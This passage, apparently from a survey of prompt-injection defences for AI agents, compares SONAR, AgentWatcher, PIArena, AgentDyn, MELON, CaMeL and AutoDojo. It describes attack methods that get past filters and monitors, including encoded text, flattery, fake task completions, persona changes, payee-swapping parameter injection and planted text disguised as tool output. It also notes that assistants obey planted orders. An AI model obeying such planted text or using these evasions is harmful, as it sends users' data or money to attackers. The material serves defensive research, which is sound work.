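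On BIPIA, a benchmark with attacks in several kinds of document, SONAR lowered the attack success rate from 32.5% to 2.0% for emails and from 83.0% to 15.0% for code. SONAR deletes at least one sentence from every document that has two or more, even if the document is harmless. On harmless documents, the average score for completing the user's task fell by 4.3 points.

SONAR looks for text that doesn't fit, which was easier in its other two benchmarks. In AlpacaFarm, the attacker wanted the model to print a fixed word, and in the other, the planted task was always of a different type from the user's. The AlpacaFarm documents were also short, averaging 3.2 sentences with the simplest attack. In a document of three sentences or fewer, no sentence's total can be more than 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so SONAR must have relied on the command check or on its fallback rule, which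 deletes the highest-scoring sentence when there is no seed. This may explain why changing the threshold had no effect on the AlpacaFarm results, though Datta and colleagues attribute this to a wide gap between the scores of planted and harmless sentences.

A simpler filter could delete any passage whose embedding has low similarity to that of the user's request. It would catch a request for a poem in a thread about an office move. But attackers already know how to raise this similarity, since they do it to get planted text selected by a search.

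Some applications have a second model paraphrase the document, which may destroy wording the attacker chose carefully. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested this on attacks disguised to suit the document's subject. Paraphrasing lowered the attacks' success rate from 14.4% to 4.4% on Haiku, from 22.2% to 10.0% on Llama and from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini. These percentages are consistent with 90 cases per test, in which case successful attacks on Haiku would have fallen from 13 to 4.

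The paraphrasing model can also follow the planted instruction. In the AlpacaFarm tests, Datta and colleagues found that it did so in 82.7% of cases. In those cases the assistant never received the instruction, so its replies looked safe. This may be acceptable if the paraphrasing model has no tools, but the assistant still works from a damaged document.

### Tracing an action back to its text

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) waits until the assistant has proposed an action, then looks for the text that led to it. In the first of its two steps, a model reads the user's task, the untrusted text and the proposed action, and the software averages the attention that the action's tokens give to each earlier token. It finds the three groups of ten tokens with the most attention, then keeps each group along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. This leaves at most 630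 tokens, however long the email thread is.

In the second step, a small monitor model compares these extracts with the task, the action and a list of rules. Some rules define injection broadly, to include text that redirects the agent, adds extra work or imitates a system message. Other rules exempt instructions that are necessary for the user's task and content from a source that the user named.

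On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentWatcher lowered the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 73% to 71%. The monitor's rules seem to account for most of that drop in attacks, because it did about as well when it read all the text instead of selected extracts. Using attention to select extracts helped more on a code-completion dataset, where it lowered the success rate of undisguised instructions from 10% to 3%. That result is somewhat reassuring, since attention can be a poor guide to what influenced an action. Each check took 8.2 seconds, so Wang and colleagues suggest running the monitor only before risky actions.

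The exceptions reduce false alarms, but an attacker may be able to use them. The manager named the thread as the source for the summary, and the stranger's email is in that thread. If the monitor applied the rule literally, it would exempt the stranger's forwarding instruction. But the monitor weighs several rules together, and the low attack success rates on AgentDojo suggest it doesn't usually make this mistake.

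### What passes a filter

In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) found that some types of attack pass filters more often than others. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each of ten types, aimed at a simulated email assistant, and ran them through three increasingly strict filters. The first looked for keywords such as "override". The second added patterns for role-play, encoded text and changes of topic, and the third also checked for requests unrelated to email and for manipulative language. The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed each filter for seven of the types.

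| Type of prompt | Keywords | Patterns | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded or disguised spelling | 84 | 72 | 76 |
| Flattery or a promised reward | 64 | 52 | 48 |
| Emotional appeal | 56 | 56 | 44 |
| False claim that the task is complete | 52 | 36 | 32 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| Command inside structured data | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| New persona for the model | 68 | 28 | 12 |

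Wang's "attack success rates" measure how often prompts got past the filter, whether or not a model would have obeyed them. Encoded text passed most often, even though it looks nothing like a user's request. Prompts that used flattery or emotion in ordinary sentences passed the strictest filter more often than openly worded orders did.

The study is small, and its results are not entirely consistent. If the strictest filter only adds checks to the second filter, it can't let through more encoded prompts, yet the rate rises from 72% to 76%, a difference of one prompt out of 25. Wang also reports a 97.6% success rate for encoded text combined with an emotional appeal, but calculated this figure with a formula. Treating the two methods' success rates as independent gives 0.76 + 0.44 − 0.76 × 0.44 = 0.87, and Wang added the rest on the assumption that the methods help each other.

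Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, measured whether a model obeyed planted text that got past a filter. They had a language model write planted requests to suit each user's task and document. The requests were for a phishing link, an advertisement, a false claim that the user's access had expired or a fake system error. The researchers delivered these requests unchanged, inside the combined attack described by Liu and colleagues, or after a program had rewritten them in response to the defence. The program made the text subtler if the filter had caught it and more forceful if the model had ignored it.

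All figures in the table are percentages. The task score measures performance on the user's tasks without an attack, and the other columns give attack success rates. The figures are averages over 13 datasets, with Qwen3-4B as the assistant's model, except in the "False information" column. That column reports a separate test on one dataset, in which the planted text gave false information to support a wrong answer.

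| Defence | Task score, no attack | Combined | Plain request | Rewritten request | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72 | 56 | 99 | 81 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4 | 11 | 86 | 67 |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22 | 37 | 58 | 78 |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58 | 50 | 92 | 82 |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 12 | 26 | 45 | 44 |
| PromptGuard | 66 | 25 | 30 | 92 | 74 |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22 | 27 | 79 | 81 |

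The first three defences remove planted text, and the other three reject the whole input if they detect an attack. Without a defence, the combined attack worked more often than the plain request. With five of the six defences, the plain request worked more often. The fake completion and the order to ignore earlier instructions apparently made the model more likely to follow the planted request, but they also made the attack easier for the filters to detect. Both attacks made the same requests, so the comparison shows the effect of this added text, not how much the match with the user's document mattered.

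DataSentinel's lower rates come partly from rejecting harmless documents, especially long ones. Attention Tracker, the detector that reads a model's attention, stopped nearly every attack, but it rejected so many harmless documents that the average task score without an attack fell from 74% to 15%.

False information defeated most of the filters because it needn't contain an instruction. PIGuard made no difference to its success rate. To detect a false answer, a filter would need the correct one for comparison, which the user can't supply because they don't know it. Geng and colleagues conclude that stopping this kind of attack may require verifying content as well as looking for commands.

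### Blocking instructions that the user needs

Filters can also fail by removing too much. Many documents contain instructions that an assistant has to follow to finish its task. A shop's checkout page may tell customers to log in first, and the removal firm may ask for a signed form before it confirms the date. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that older benchmarks contain few instructions like these, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds.

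Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent must read to succeed, and requires the agent to change its plan as it learns more. Combining the tasks with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. Two classifiers, ProtectAI and PIGuard, reduced task completion to nearly zero because they couldn't distinguish the helpful instructions from the malicious ones. Defences that changed only the prompt reduced task completion less, but let too many attacks through.

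Geng and colleagues also tested several defences on AgentDyn, using GPT-4o. Without a defence, the agent completed 56% of the tasks and 40% of the attacks succeeded. DataFilter lowered task completion to 25% and attack success to 3%, while PromptArmor lowered them to 6% and 1%. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, the agent completed more tasks with DataFilter (68%) than without it (52%), so the drop on AgentDyn would have been hard to predict.

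The wording of an instruction may not reveal whether it is helpful. Li and colleagues point out that the same sentence can be trustworthy in a shop's menu and suspicious in a customer's review. A filter therefore has to take into account where the sentence came from and who could have written it. SONAR's check for commands uses only the sentence itself, so it would presumably delete a useful request to log in.

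AgentWatcher did better than the nine defences Wang and colleagues compared it with. With GPT-4o, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 48.3% of the tasks. In one false alarm, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and an email from someone called Alice gave her password and asked the user to buy a light bulb through her account. The monitor flagged the email as an injection, but the benchmark counts it as harmless. Many people would still want the agent to stop and ask, because the email requests a purchase outside the user's task.

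### The same payment to a different account

An action check examines what the assistant is about to do, regardless of how the planted text is worded. This works well if the attacker wants the assistant to do something unusual. When the manager has asked for a summary, a check that limits the assistant to the tools needed for summarizing will stop it from forwarding the thread. The check is much less useful when the attack requires the same tool as the user's request.

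Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay the firm's invoice, which is in the thread. The assistant has to read the thread and call the payment tool. An attacker adds an email that seems to come from the firm and gives a different account number. The attack requires no extra tool or step, and it changes only one argument of the payment, the payee. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, call this parameter injection.

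A list of permitted tools doesn't help, because the task requires the payment tool. Task Shield, a defence from 2025, checks whether each tool call is aligned with the user's stated goal. Paying the removal firm is clearly aligned with that goal, and the check can reject the wrong account only if it has a way to verify the right one. AgentWatcher has a similar gap, because one of its rules exempts any instruction that leads to a tool call the task needs.

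A check's effectiveness depends on how precisely the manager worded the request. Ma and colleagues divide user tasks into three groups, and the table shows how those groups apply to this case.

| The manager's request | What the manager has fixed | Can a check find the wrong account? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 12,000 dollars to a stated account | Action, amount and payee | Yes, by comparing the numbers |
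| Pay the removal firm's invoice | Action only | Only with a trusted record of the firm's account |
| Do what the firm's last email asks | Nothing | No, and a different action could pass too |

In their experiments, attacks succeeded much more often on the last kind of task than on the other two. The experiments also included attacks that needed other tools, so they don't measure how often a changed payee gets through. The results do suggest that resemblance depends partly on the user's request, because a vague request lets many different actions look like what the user wanted.

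MELON, another defence from 2025, tests whether an action depends on the user's request. It runs the agent a second time with the same tool results but replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, and MELON stops the agent. A planted order to forward the thread should produce the same call in both runs, however natural it sounds.

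MELON may detect the attack in the payee case, depending on what the planted email says. If the email is a complete order to pay a certain sum to a certain account, the agent may obey it in both runs, and MELON would detect the attack. If the email only says that the firm's account has changed, the agent has no reason to pay anyone while the manager's request is hidden. The suspicious payment then appears only in the real run, as a legitimate payment would, so MELON would probably miss it. MELON could also stop legitimate work when the manager has asked the assistant to follow the firm's instructions, because the agent might follow them in both runs.

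### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep the assistant safe even if a model treats everything in the planted text as true. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted content. It writes a short program that sets out every step, such as finding the invoice, extracting the amount and account number, and making the payment. A second model reads the emails and extracts the values the program needs, but it can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

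A stranger's email therefore can't add a step to the program, because the first model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. This protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack, so it works even if the email imitates the manager's style perfectly. The email can still affect the values that the second model extracts. Wang and colleagues describe CaMeL's policy for sending email, which requires that the recipients come from the user and that every recipient have permission to read the contents. This policy would stop an assistant from sending private files to a stranger.

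For the invoice, a similar policy could require the payee's account number to come from the user. This would block the payment to the attacker, but also the correct payment, since the firm's real account number is in the same email thread. The application would have to look up the account in a trusted record or ask the manager to confirm it, because CaMeL can show that the number came from an email but not which of the two emails is genuine.

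The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an answer is true. If the manager asks what the move will cost, the program has the second model extract a price from the thread. A planted email can lead that model to return 2,000 dollars instead of 12,000. The program still runs as planned, the answer goes only to the manager, and no policy is broken. Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which the assistant emails the right person but includes a phishing advertisement in the body. Near-target attacks are often meant to make small changes like these, which don't alter the sequence of actions.

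Planning in advance loses few tasks when the user's request determines all the steps. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL kept successful attacks close to zero on AgentDojo and still completed a high share of tasks. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to revise its plan, so a defence that could never revise its plan would lose at most about 6% of the tasks for that reason. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require revision, and CaMeL completed a far smaller share of them, as did two other defences that depend on an initial plan. For example, if the firm's email says that the office must first book a lift, a program written before anyone read the email has no step for booking it.

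### Attackers who adapt

Most published success rates come from a fixed set of attacks, and a defence may stop these by detecting their familiar wording. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against attackers who knew how each defence worked and had access to the model's weights and plenty of computing power. Ma and colleagues report that the attacks' success rate rose above 90% for many of the defences. People often helped to write the attacks, so the test was demanding and would be hard for other researchers to repeat.

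AutoDojo, from June 2026, gives the attacker much less information. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user has asked, and learns only whether an attack succeeds. A language model starts with known attacks, ranks them by how many different user tasks they hijack, suggests why some did better, and writes a new version. One method is to make the planted text look like another entry in the surrounding tool output, such as one more hotel review, so that its format resembles ordinary data instead of a user's message.

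PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded even with the weaker attacker. Five of the ten defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent near zero, and AutoDojo got past all of them except Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use and updates the restrictions as the agent works. A newer model might ignore more of the text that gets past a filter, but the filter would be no better at detecting that text.

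Developers' own adaptive tests tend to be more favourable. Datta and colleagues searched for text that would lower one of SONAR's scores, the probability that a planted sentence contradicts the user's instruction. Attacks still succeeded at most 1.92% of the time. But they didn't try to change the other score or avoid the check for commands, so an attacker who targeted all three might do better. Two adaptive attacks on AgentWatcher, aimed at both the monitor and the assistant, succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. But Wang and colleagues ran them only on code completion, where the monitor didn't have to judge whether a payment was legitimate.

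The results for Progent suggest that limits on actions are harder to get around than filters on text, because an attacker can't give the agent another tool by rewording the planted text. But those limits can also block actions that the user's task needs. On AgentDyn, where agents have more tools than in AgentDojo, Li and colleagues found that agents using Progent completed far fewer tasks, because accurate access rules are difficult to set for a large set of tools. An operator who wants this protection may therefore have to give each assistant fewer tools and a narrower job.
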